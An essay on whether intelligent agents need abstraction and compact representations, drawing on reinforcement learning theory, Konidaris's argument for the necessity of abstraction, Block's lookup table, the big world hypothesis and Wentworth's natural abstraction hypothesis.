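# Abstraction as a Component of Intelligence: Do Agents in the Real World Need Compact Representations?

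## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs abstraction?

To abstract is to treat many detailed situations or courses of action as one because the differences between them do not matter for the purpose at hand. For example, a road map leaves out details that a driver does not need, and the word "tree" covers plants that differ in many ways. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science hold that no agent could act well in a world as detailed as ours without abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) traces the interest in abstraction to the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI, whose organisers hoped to find out how machines could "form abstractions and concepts". Other researchers think abstraction is one strategy among several, and point to agents that seem to get by on stored examples, direct reaction to their surroundings,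 or large amounts of search and training.

*The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the case for abstraction with a hiker who has camped just east of a river and finds herself on the western side at sunset. She plans to cross the river and then walk towards the camp. "West of the river" covers many places, and "cross the river" covers many sequences of steps. Without such groupings, she would have to plan the whole trip as individual body movements, such as turning her left leg a certain number of degrees and setting her foot down beside a particular rock.

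### The forest as a decision problem

Researchers usually state the hiker's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, which has six parts. Each state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as her position and posture, the weather, and the height of the river. The actions are the small movements she can make. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a step onto a wet stone usually takes her to the far side of the stone but occasionally into the water. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such move, say 1 for reaching the tent and 0 for anything else. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an early one. The sixth part is the probability of starting in each state.

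A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the hiker wants the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The closer γ is to 1, the longer her horizon, which is the number of future steps that matter to her decision. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. If a plank of the bridge weakens with every crossing, the state has to include the number of past crossings.

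A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). In Abel's version of the forest, six abstract states are enough, including the bridge, the camp and three regions of the woods west of the river. When the clouds shift or a bird flies past, only the detailed state changes, but when the hiker reaches the bridge, both change. She chooses her actions by φ(s) alone, so she behaves identically in all detailed states that φ maps to the same abstract state.

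That restriction can rule out good plans. If one corner of a region hides a bog, a hiker who cannot tell that corner from the rest of the region cannot plan to avoid it. Less obviously, the simplified problem may no longer be Markov. Walking a hundred paces east from somewhere in the western woods may or may not bring the hiker to the bank. How long she has already been walking would help predict whether it does, but the abstract state leaves that out. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a four-state example in which merging two states has this effect, and derives conditions under which an abstraction preserves the Markov property.

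Action abstraction simplifies behaviour as φ simplifies situations. Its usual form is the option, which has three components: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. The option "cross the river" may start anywhere on the west bank near the bridge. Its policy chooses each step along the planks, and it stops with probability 1 on the east bank and 0 before that. The hiker makes one choice instead of several hundred. On some accounts the two kinds of abstraction are connected, because an abstract action is defined as a behaviour that takes the agent from one abstract state to another.

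Which details to drop depends on the purpose, so these definitions alone don't settle it. The same place can support several abstractions. *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* gives the example of a museum, which a visitor may map by its rooms or by its artists. Even for a single purpose, an abstraction can be finer or coarser. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a range from bisimulation, which merges two states only if they match in their rewards and in their chances of leading to each group of states, to a coarser partition that merges all states with the same best action. The coarser partition merges a spot beside the bridge with a spot an hour's walk away whenever "go east" is the best action in both.

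### Compression, loss and generalisation

Lossless compression is one of three ideas that are easy to confuse with abstraction. A computer can compress a detailed map of the forest into a smaller file and restore every rock from it without treating any two places as the same. Common definitions of abstraction are too loose to exclude this. Abel adopts one from Giunchiglia and Walsh, who define abstraction as mapping a representation of a problem onto a new representation, but mere relabelling also fits that definition. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* considers the extreme case of a mapping that sends nine distinct states to nine distinct states. This mapping supports correct predictions of reward and the best possible behaviour, yet the paper does not count it as really "abstract". The claim that intelligence needs abstraction has content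 only if abstraction means a many-to-one mapping.

A many-to-one representation, which treats different situations as the same, is not necessarily a useful abstraction. A hiker who cannot see through fog which side of the river she is on has lost information without gaining a useful abstraction. Ho and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a drive for simplicity compresses everything into one undifferentiated representation. They call it the ultimate abstraction and observe that it cannot support good decisions. Whether an abstraction is useful depends on which details it discards. "West of the river" is useful to the hiker because it leaves out the colour of the trees but keeps which side of the river she is on.

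Generalisation means acting well in new situations by drawing on earlier ones. Abstraction is one means of achieving it, but an abstraction that works in one task may not help in the next. *Reward-predictive representations* has an agent learn a grid task in which the cells in each column behave alike, then face a second task with the same columns but different rewards and transitions. If the agent's abstraction keeps what it needs to predict rewards, the agent can reuse it to plan a new policy. An abstraction that keeps only what the agent needed to earn the most reward in the first task does not carry over, although it serves that task just as perfectly. Even the better abstraction would be useless in a later task where the cells were grouped by row. An agent might also handle a new case by finding the most similar old one in a large store of examples, but whether that involves abstraction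 is disputed.

### Four ways of being compact

The usual reason for wanting abstractions is that they give compact representations, internal descriptions much smaller than what they describe. "Smaller" has at least four meanings here, and a description can be smaller in one sense but not in another.

If a forest one kilometre square is divided into one-metre squares and the hiker can face eight directions, there are eight million possible states, compared with six in the abstract version. If all states are equally likely, identifying her state takes about 23 bits, or yes-or-no answers, compared with 2.6 in the abstract version. The number of bits also depends on how often each state occurs. If she spends half her time in one of the six regions and divides the rest equally among the other five, an efficient code averages about 2.2 bits, although there are still six states.

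Dimensions are the separate quantities in a description. The detailed map has three, two coordinates and a heading, so by this measure it was already compact. It would still be compact if position varied continuously, even though the number of states would then be infinite. A colour photograph of the same scene with a million pixels has three million dimensions, so researchers who train agents on camera images often have dimensions in mind. For example, *Learning Markov State Abstractions* uses abstraction because the original state space is "too high-dimensional for tractable learning".

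Parameters are the stored numbers that determine how a system behaves. A neural network that sorts photographs of the forest into six regions may have millions of them, even though its output is compact. By contrast, a device that always steers towards the brighter side needs only one or two parameters and may have no internal map. A brain or program that is compact by one measure may not be compact by others, so a claim that agents need compact representations is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

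### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that suitable abstractions help some agents with limited resources learn faster or plan with less computation. A few good examples are enough to establish this, and hardly anyone denies it.

A stronger version of the claim is that abstraction is a practical necessity, so no agent with realistic memory, time and experience could act well in a detailed world without it. A single agent that acted well in such a world with realistic resources, and contained nothing that counted as a compact representation on the measure in question, would refute this. Abel leans towards this version, judging that the capacity to learn and use abstract representations is "likely to be an essential cognitive skill of any intelligent agent".

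The argument that intelligence needs abstraction is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that nobody can form and retain a distinct idea of every bird, beast and leaf. He thought people form general ideas by leaving out what is peculiar to each thing. A child, for example, forms the idea "man" by dropping what belongs only to Peter or only to James and keeping what they share. *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas* objects that abstraction cannot be the source of all general representations, because it has to work on some that already exist, and these must be innate. An agent might therefore need abstractions without having learned all of them.

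The strongest version of the claim is that abstraction is logically necessary, so no possible agent could do without it. As a claim about behaviour, this looks false. Every finite MDP has a best policy that assigns one action to each state. An agent with enough memory could store that policy as a table with eight million rows, look up the row for its exact situation, and walk home perfectly without treating any two situations as the same. There are serious practical questions about how the agent would get this table, and how long the table would become if the state included the weather and the position of every branch, but they don't show that abstraction is logically necessary.

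There are two ways to defend the claim that intelligence logically requires abstraction, and both weaken it. The first is to make abstraction part of the definition of intelligence. *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* reports a mainstream view in cognitive science and philosophy that using abstract concepts that combine with each other is a mark of real thought. If that is right, any system properly called "artificial intelligence" must handle such concepts. The table then doesn't count as intelligent, though it still gets the hiker home. The second is to say that the table already abstracts, because it groups together all the situations whose rows read "step east". But then any policy with more states than actions involves abstraction, and the claim no longer excludes anything. The version worth arguing about concerns what an agent stores and computes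 with before it acts. The table doesn't abstract in that sense, because it keeps eight million separate rows.

The same caution applies to systems whose designers did not build in any abstractions. Such a system may well abstract implicitly, but that claim is a finding only if some measurement could have shown it to be false.

### What the case for abstraction establishes

Ho and colleagues' wording fits more than one of these versions. In their summary, they write that agents with finite space, time and data "can benefit" from abstract representations, but in their introduction they call abstractions "essential". Most of the paper reviews work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward by trial and error, and that work supports the milder wording.

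Abstraction can help an agent explore and generalise. Suppose the hiker wants to learn to fish. She tries spots at random until she notices that some stretches of the river have more vegetation. She can then deliberately sample both kinds of stretch and apply what she learns to another river. An agent can find useful groupings like these from how the states in a domain connect. One method, the successor representation, describes each state by how likely the agent is to visit other states from it. Places west of the river connect mostly to one another, so they get similar descriptions. These descriptions leave out reward, so they remain useful when the goal changes. A preference for simple representations also protects an agent from overfitting to one task.

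Abstraction also involves a trade-off between how quickly an agent learns and how good its solution is. The hiker has to find her way to the bridge every morning. She can learn every tree and shortcut and end up with an excellent route, or she can learn just enough to reach the river and follow it. The second plan takes far less learning but means extra walking each day, so the better choice depends on how many mornings she has. A learning program faces the same trade-off when it groups states into clusters. Larger clusters make learning quicker but the final policy worse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that carrying abstractions from one task to another can also do harm, and cite methods that guard against it.

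Third, abstraction can reduce the computation needed for planning. When a planner simulates possible futures, the number of plans multiplies with each step ahead. Merging states that have the same best action removes some of the branches that chance events create. Other planners work backwards from outcomes by sweeping repeatedly over every state. Options, which are courses of action that can last several steps, let each sweep carry information about future reward further back. An agent can also learn its abstractions and plans together if it trains the abstract states to predict reward.

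This evidence shows that methods can learn sooner or plan with less computation when they have a good abstraction, but not that methods without one must fail. Ho and colleagues base the word "essential" on a short argument near the start of the paper that learning takes time and experience, planning takes memory and thought, and these demands grow exponentially as problems grow. Exponential growth would defeat an agent that treated every detail separately, but this doesn't establish that abstraction is the only way to avoid it. George Konidaris, a computer scientist who considers the ability to form task-specific abstract representations a requirement of general intelligence, has argued directly for that stronger position.

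## Why would a finite agent need compact representations?

Konidaris (2019) argues in *On the necessity of abstraction* that an agent needs detailed senses and a body that can move in many ways if it is to do many different things. A machine built only for chess can't also juggle, drive across a country and write sonnets. But these capabilities make each individual task harder, and Konidaris holds that many tasks are feasible only in a formulation that contains little besides the task itself. Nobody can give the agent all these formulations in advance, because nobody knows which tasks it will meet, so it must be able to build a small formulation for each new problem.

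Konidaris uses chess as an example. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play better than any person after about four hours of playing against itself. Its designers had done part of the work by giving it the board as an 8 by 8 array, in which each square is empty or holds one of six types of piece in one of two colours, and by giving it the legal moves as its actions. A robot at a real board gets colour images from a camera and can act only by driving the motors in its joints. Konidaris shows three boards that look very different but have the pieces in the same position. AlphaZero would get the same input for all three. The robot gets three different arrays of pixels, and it will get others when someone moves the lamp or brings a larger set of pieces, although none of these differences matter to the game.

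Konidaris models everything the robot does as a single MDP, which he calls the ego-MDP. Its states include everything the robot can sense, and its actions include everything the motors can do. Only the rewards, and perhaps the discount factor, change from task to task. To play chess using a small MDP, the robot has to abstract both the states and the actions. If it sends its motors fifty commands a second and takes four seconds to move a piece, it issues 8,000 commands in a game of forty moves. With one abstract action per move, it would choose only 40 actions. In a later talk, *Signal to Symbol (via Skills)*, Konidaris describes the aim as a representation that reflects the complexity of the task rather than that of the agent.

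Konidaris's argument depends mostly on the premise that an agent needs the small formulation. He writes that building a representation like AlphaZero's is the "only computationally feasible way" for a general AI to learn chess, but his paper is a short review and doesn't derive this from any bound on computation. A robot that learned to play chess well from camera images, without anything resembling such a representation, would refute the premise. Deep neural networks that learn video games from raw pixels may be counterexamples, though Konidaris suspects that they succeed partly by abstracting. His other premises are more secure. People learn chess although nothing like it appears in our evolutionary history, so evolution can't have supplied the representation.

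### How many situations there are

Counting possible inputs gives the disputed premise some support. An image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input size in research on video games, has 7,056 pixels. If each can take 256 grey levels, there are 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. No agent could store a separate response to every one, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The chessboard array has at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 10⁷¹, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve pieces. Specifying an image therefore takes 56,448 bits, while specifying a board takes at most 237.

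Limited memory doesn't stop an agent from storing everything it ever sees. The figures above count all possible images, and almost all of those are static that no camera will ever record. A camera that takes thirty images a second for eighty years records about 76 billion. At one byte per pixel, they fill about 530 terabytes, which a data centre can easily hold.

But the stored images would rarely match a new one. To learn from experience what an action does in a given state, an agent has to meet that state more than once. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) calls this the recurrence problem. If an agent receives T observations at random from X equally likely ones, the probability that any of them repeats is about 1 − exp(−T²/2X). With 76 billion images, the chance of even one repeat falls below a half once X exceeds about 4 × 10²¹. Real images are far from equally likely,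 which makes repeats more common, but a little noise can make them rare again. If the camera points at one motionless chessboard and each pixel flickers at random between two neighbouring grey levels, the scene has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶, or about 10²¹²⁴, versions, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice.

An agent that learns from camera images therefore has to treat some different images alike. Li goes further, concluding that finite memory and energy force an agent to represent things as discrete symbols, which makes language and logic necessary. The recurrence problem doesn't support this conclusion, because an agent could apply past experience to new images without symbols, either by comparing them with stored ones or by learning a smooth function that gives similar outputs for similar images.

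Even with the right grouping, the chessboard array has up to 10⁷¹ arrangements, too many for a table, so AlphaZero still has to generalise from positions it has encountered to new ones.

### Block's lookup table

An agent that started with all the answers would not need to learn. The philosopher Ned Block described one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party talks sensibly. Whenever the other party types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints the next line. It can converse for the full hour without ever treating two conversations as the same. Many people would accept sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence, but the machine shows, like the hiker's table, that suitable behaviour doesn't logically require abstraction.

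Block thought the machine plainly lacked intelligence, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. His argument implies only that some internal structures fail to produce intelligence, not that a single kind succeeds, so it doesn't rescue the logical claim by showing that abstraction is what the machine lacks. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process, since it only gives the answers its makers programmed it to give. Neither view implies that producing those answers requires abstraction.

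Block's machine is logically possible, but its table would be too large to build in practice. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of 100 words, less than a minute of talk, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, and a 100-word reply to each takes about 1,300 bits, so the table needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits. Most of these conversations are nonsense that Block's programmers would leave out, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ conversations would remain, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

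For some subjects, a finite table of all the answers is logically impossible. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, so Choi argues that any finite rulebook that can answer all of them must contain an algorithm. Choi then says that a system memorises if its description gets longer as the number of different answers increases, and knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers ever more answers. A multiplication table has to grow with every number added to it, while the rules of long multiplication stay the same length. The argument from infinity matters less for real agents than the one from storage, since a real agent only ever meets finitely many problems.

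Under both arguments, the agent needs a compact representation only in the sense that its stored description must take far fewer bits than a list of answers. It doesn't need to have few internal states or to merge one problem with another. For example, a program for long multiplication treats many cases as one by applying the same rules to the digits in every column, but it still has to distinguish 34 × 182 from 34 × 183 because the answers differ.

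### Agents smaller than their world

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed don't expect larger memories to solve the problem. Their big world hypothesis of 2024, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They think this will remain true even if computing power keeps growing exponentially. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. If he is right, better computers enlarge the world along with the agent. A notice of an earlier talk by Javed, in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), adds that such an agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. More experience would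 therefore ease the recurrence problem without removing this limit.

Even in a large world, some tasks require little information. The hiker can ignore nearly all of the universe, and a chess player needs at most 237 bits to know where the pieces are. In a related result, *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) proves performance bounds for a learning agent that works with its own "agent states". These bounds do not depend on how many states the environment has. How well the agent can perform still depends on its agent states, just as the hiker's route depends on whether one of her regions hides a bog.

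The big world hypothesis is hard to state in the standard model of an agent, because that model places the agent outside its environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that does reasonably well in every computable environment, is not computable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that such theories need an agent larger than its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts in.

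Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They consider environments in which every location follows the same local rule and any computation can take place. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent occupies a finite region of the environment, with separate locations for its inputs, outputs and internal state. Because its internal state is finite, the agent can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. A larger agent can produce more sequences but never all of them, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

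Much of this follows from assuming an infinite environment, but a finite world gives a similar result. If the world consists of n bits and the agent makes up m of those bits, each state of the agent is compatible with 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states of the world, so an agent inside its world cannot have a separate internal state for every state of that world. In this one sense a many-to-one mapping is logically necessary, but this is true of any part of the world, including a stone.

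Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the agent must keep learning, not that it must abstract. They prove this for agents whose goal is to maximise what they call interactivity. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour from nothing, minus the length of the shortest program that generates it from the agent's past behaviour. An agent scores highly if its behaviour is complex but predictable from its experience. An agent that stops learning falls short of the best possible score on a version of this measure that agents can estimate from their own prediction errors.

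*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) also uses the picture of a small agent in a big world to argue for continual learning. Sutton's reason, given in the interview, is that an agent's approximations should suit the part of the world it is in rather than all the others. This suggests that, instead of forming reusable abstractions, a limited agent could keep a fairly detailed account of its present surroundings and overwrite it when it moves on.

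*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the platonic representation hypothesis, a single underlying function produces reality, and large models will approximate it ever more closely, because the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer functions can solve them all. If so, a general agent might need one good representation of everything rather than a new one for each task. Konidaris's conclusion would then be too strong, although the single representation would still have to fit in finite memory.

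### From a thermostat to reusable abstractions

Limited capacity alone implies little about abstraction, as a thermostat shows. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* describes one with two belief states, "off" and "heating", so every possible condition of the house, its furniture and its occupants has to correspond to one of the two. This mapping suits a purpose, so it counts as an abstraction in a thin sense. But an engineer chose it, it never changes, and it is useful only for switching a heater. If such a mapping were enough, the claim that intelligence needs abstraction would be trivially true.

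Limited capacity forces an agent to lose information, but it does not ensure that the agent drops the right details. If a thermostat's sensor sticks at 18 degrees, the thermostat still maps many states of the house onto one, but it has lost the only fact it needed, the current temperature. Something other than finite size, such as design, evolution or learning, has to determine which information an agent drops.

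Konidaris's robot differs from the thermostat partly in the range of its tasks. Variety alone doesn't require an agent to form its own abstractions, since an engineer who knew of a hundred tasks could install a hundred devices, each with its own fixed mapping. Some of the tasks must also be new, so that the agent benefits from knowledge that isn't tied to a single goal. Richens and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents need world models* that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the agent's policy. Such a model serves many goals, but their conclusion doesn't imply that it is compact.

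An agent with little experience also has to reuse what it learns. The robot could learn each new task from scratch if it could practise for a million years, but with only a few dozen attempts it has to draw on earlier tasks. If it has learned to recognise a cup from any angle, it can use this both when it lays the table and when it washes up. Such reuse requires a grouping that works for both tasks, unlike the thermostat's.

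Limited time matters even to an agent that has nothing left to learn. With a perfect physical model of the board, the pieces and its own arm, the robot could in principle compare every possible series of motor commands and pick the best, but it has only minutes on the chess clock. Like the hiker, it is better off choosing among larger actions, such as "move the pawn to e4".

These premises bring the argument close to Konidaris's conclusion. A general agent that meets new tasks with little experience and little time needs knowledge it can carry from one task to another and use quickly. This is a good reason to expect structured abstractions, but not a proof, because a large memory with a good measure of similarity might do the same job without the agent forming any categories.

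### Ignoring instead of grouping

A limited agent can also handle too many possibilities by ignoring most of them. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) studies a decision maker who tries to learn which of N possibilities is true, with a memory that has only M states. The world is small if N is small compared with M, and big otherwise.

Suppose a driver wants to know which of three equally likely faults makes his car rattle. Each journey gives him a clue, which points to the true fault half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. With unlimited memory, he could count the clues and would eventually be certain. If he had only three memory states, he could use one for each fault and always believe the latest clue, which would make him right half the time.

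Alternatively, he can ignore the third fault. His three memory states then stand for confidence in the first fault, uncertainty, and confidence in the second. A clue for either of these faults moves him one step towards confidence in it, except that he seldom leaves a confident state when a clue contradicts it. Clues for the third fault have no effect. He is right nearly 80 per cent of the time when the true fault is one of the first two, and always wrong when it is the third. His average is about 53 per cent, which is slightly better than when he considers all three faults.

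The result depends on the quality of the clues. If a clue is I times as likely to point to the true fault as to each of the others, the driver who considers all three faults is right with probability I/(I + 2), and the driver who ignores one is right with probability (2/3) × I²/(1 + I²). Leung proves that ignoring a fault gives the higher probability whenever I is above 1 but below some threshold, which is 3 under these two formulas. At I = 5, the driver who considers all three is right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the driver who ignores one.

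Leung also has more general results that go beyond these two schemes. For any N above 2 and any M at least as large as N, there are environments in which the best scheme ignores some possibility, even though the memory has room for all of them. The possibilities most likely to be ignored are those that are improbable, matter little, or are hard to tell apart from another. If N stays fixed and M becomes large enough, the best scheme ignores nothing. If N grows at least as fast as M, and no small group of possibilities accounts for much of the probability, the decision maker learns almost nothing, however well he uses his memory.

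Grouping is still useful in Leung's model, because the decision maker has to summarise his evidence. If he remembers only the most recent signals, a million memory states can hold the last six when there are ten different signals, but only the last two when there are a thousand. A better scheme groups signal histories by how strongly they favour each possibility, and Leung's bound on its errors doesn't depend on the number of different signals. So the best use of a small memory may be to group the evidence and ignore some of the hypotheses.

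Leung's assumption that every possibility has its own best action limits what this shows about abstraction. In the driver's case, it means that no single repair fixes two faults. If the same repair fixed the second and third faults, the driver could treat them as one without losing anything that mattered to him. Whether a limited agent should group possibilities or ignore them therefore depends on how many situations in its world have the same best response.

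## Is the world regular enough to be summarised?

Suppose a world has a million situations and two possible actions, and a separate toss of a fair coin decided the best action for each situation. An agent could sort the situations into just two abstract states, one for each action, but it would almost certainly have no compact way to tell which state a situation belongs to. It would need a list of a million bits, and fewer than one in 500 such lists have a description even ten bits shorter.

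The hiker's forest is more regular than this. The best step is usually the same at neighbouring spots, and the shape of a cloud hardly ever affects whether the bridge will hold. A small summary is useful to an agent only if the details it leaves out rarely matter, which depends on both the world and the agent's purpose. An agent's limited memory and experience may explain why it needs summaries, but they don't guarantee that good ones exist.

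### Strong ties within, weak ties between

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave an early reason to expect good summaries. He thought that most complex systems consist of units that contain smaller units. A later commentary by Mie Augier and Simon, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, gives the examples of molecules made of atoms and organs made of cells. The parts of a unit interact much more densely and quickly with each other than with the parts of other units. Simon called such systems "nearly decomposable". In a fully decomposable system, the units would not affect each other at all (*Complex systems*, 2011).

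Simon's example, according to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat flow in an insulated building. Suppose the building has ten rooms with thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into ten cubicles. At first all 100 cubicles have different temperatures. Within minutes the cubicles in each room are about equally warm, but the rooms take a day to even out. A forecaster can therefore predict tomorrow's temperatures from ten room averages instead of 100 cubicle temperatures. But predicting one cubicle's temperature two minutes from now still requires the current temperatures of that cubicle and its neighbours.

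Simon described the world as largely "empty", meaning that most things are only weakly connected to most others. If so, short descriptions should often lose little. But *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)* also notes that complex systems without a hierarchical structure may largely escape our observation, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. The world may seem orderly to us partly because we study the parts we can summarise.

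Societies fit Simon's picture less well than buildings do. *Complex systems* points out that a business lobby can influence both a government's policies and a company's strategy without being part of either. *Simon on complexity* (2013) also judges Simon's account of social life significantly incomplete, because it leaves out the theory of complex adaptive systems, which later researchers use to model societies.

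### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can express it, and that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, will settle on roughly the same summaries.

A gas is the standard example. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. Yet the temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict almost everything the air will do to its surroundings. Collisions magnify tiny differences so fast that an observer soon can't use the molecules' earlier positions to predict their later ones. Wentworth argues that this holds whatever the observer wants to know.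 Even someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour can't predict it any better from a detailed record than from the temperature, pressure and volume.

Wentworth also has a mathematical result about distance, the telephone theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let X₀ be the original message and Xₜ what the t-th player hears, where each player hears only the one before. The number of bits of information Xₜ contains about X₀ can't increase along the line or fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each player passes on practically everything they still know about the original. Over a long enough distance, information therefore either survives almost perfectly or disappears.

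The theorem doesn't determine how much information survives. If the players passed along a sealed letter, all of it would survive, and the "summary" would be as long as the message. The claim that only a few numbers survive in our world is empirical, and Wentworth usually argues for it by saying that science could hardly work as it does otherwise. He once described the claim as more or less proven, but when critics objected that the theorems don't deal with dimension at all, he agreed that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics.

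### Natural latents and the biased coin

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents can make the same predictions with very different latent variables. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable has a counterpart in Bob's model. They answer that it must be a natural latent, meaning it meets two conditions.

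The first condition, mediation, is that the parts of the system are independent of each other given the latent. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, and the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The flips are the parts and the bias is the latent. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about one flip from the others. After seeing about 700 heads in the first 999 flips, they would give the last flip about a 70 per cent chance of heads, up from 50 per cent at the start. Someone who already knows that the bias is exactly 0.7 would learn nothing about the last flip from the other 999.

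The second condition, redundancy, is that an observer can still recover the latent when any one part is missing. If 700 of the 1,000 flips are heads, hiding one flip changes the estimated bias by less than 0.001, which is small compared with the uncertainty of about 0.014 that remains even with all 1,000 flips. The bias meets the first condition exactly and the second approximately.

Small changes to the example break it. An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, points out that two flips have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. The exact number of heads in 1,000 flips isn't a natural latent either. Someone who knows that there were exactly 700 heads and sees 999 of the flips can work out the last one, so the flips are not independent given the count. It is also impossible to recover the exact count with one flip hidden. The bias works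 as a summary because it doesn't determine the exact number of heads.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is easiest to see with two batches of 1,000 flips. With two parts, recovering the latent when one is missing means recovering it from the other alone, which is how they state redundancy in general. The two batches agree about 98 per cent of the time on which side of the coin comes up more often, and seeing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that any variable that makes the batches independent must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This is because information present in both batches must come from whatever connects them, and a variable that makes them independent must contain everything that connects them.

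So if Alice's concept is a natural latent, she can compute it from any latent variable Bob might use, provided that he makes the same predictions about the two parts and his variable also makes them independent. Only natural latents guarantee this, because Bob could use either part as his latent variable, and Alice's concept would then have to be computable from that part alone.

Bob's freedom to do this also limits what the theorem shows about abstraction. If his latent variable is a raw record of 1,000 flips, Alice can calculate the bias from it, but Bob has summarised nothing. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a system with limited capacity to pass information between its parts would tend to represent the natural latent, but they offer this as an intuition. They also note that many systems have no natural latent. Two parts of a system have an exact natural latent only if some feature of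 the first always equals some feature of the second and the parts are otherwise independent.

### Gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis

Critics who worked through Wentworth's earlier proofs in 2023 found that most concerned infinite distances, whereas useful abstractions have a limited range. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing beside it, but noise wipes out information about that speed long before it reaches another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and the 2025 theorems largely resolve the problem because they apply to finite systems and bound the error.

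A harder problem is that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near a point on the left or both near a point on the right. The position of either particle reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed. Wentworth replies that physical influences act locally, which strongly favours dividing the world into small neighbouring regions. The critics doubt that this excludes the centre of mass, which physicists routinely use.

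The theorems also measure how much information two descriptions share, not how hard it is to compute one from the other. A one-way function scrambles a message in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent under the theorems, yet nobody could use one in place of the other. Wentworth agreed that a theory of abstraction has to deal with this. If two minds shared natural latents only in scrambled form, they would not share concepts in any useful sense.

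### Do different minds need the same summaries?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds converge on the same abstractions, they do so because they resemble each other. Its example is a world of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, in which an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel underneath. One agent scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. If it has to keep its program short, it will probably group the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". Another agent has the same senses and limits but scores for white pixels on the rim and black ones in the middle, so it will probably group them into "rim" and "middle". An agent that doesn't have to keep its program short can store a separate instruction for every pixel.

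If agents need similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they converge on the same abstractions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents have identical abstractions. Wentworth replies that, of these, agents need only surroundings that are mostly the same. Different senses slow convergence but don't prevent it, since people can't see radio waves but still came to use the concept. He says that if capable agents with different goals failed to converge, that would count against his view. But his prediction covers only agents with fairly general abilities, and he expects narrower agents to use only some of the natural abstractions.

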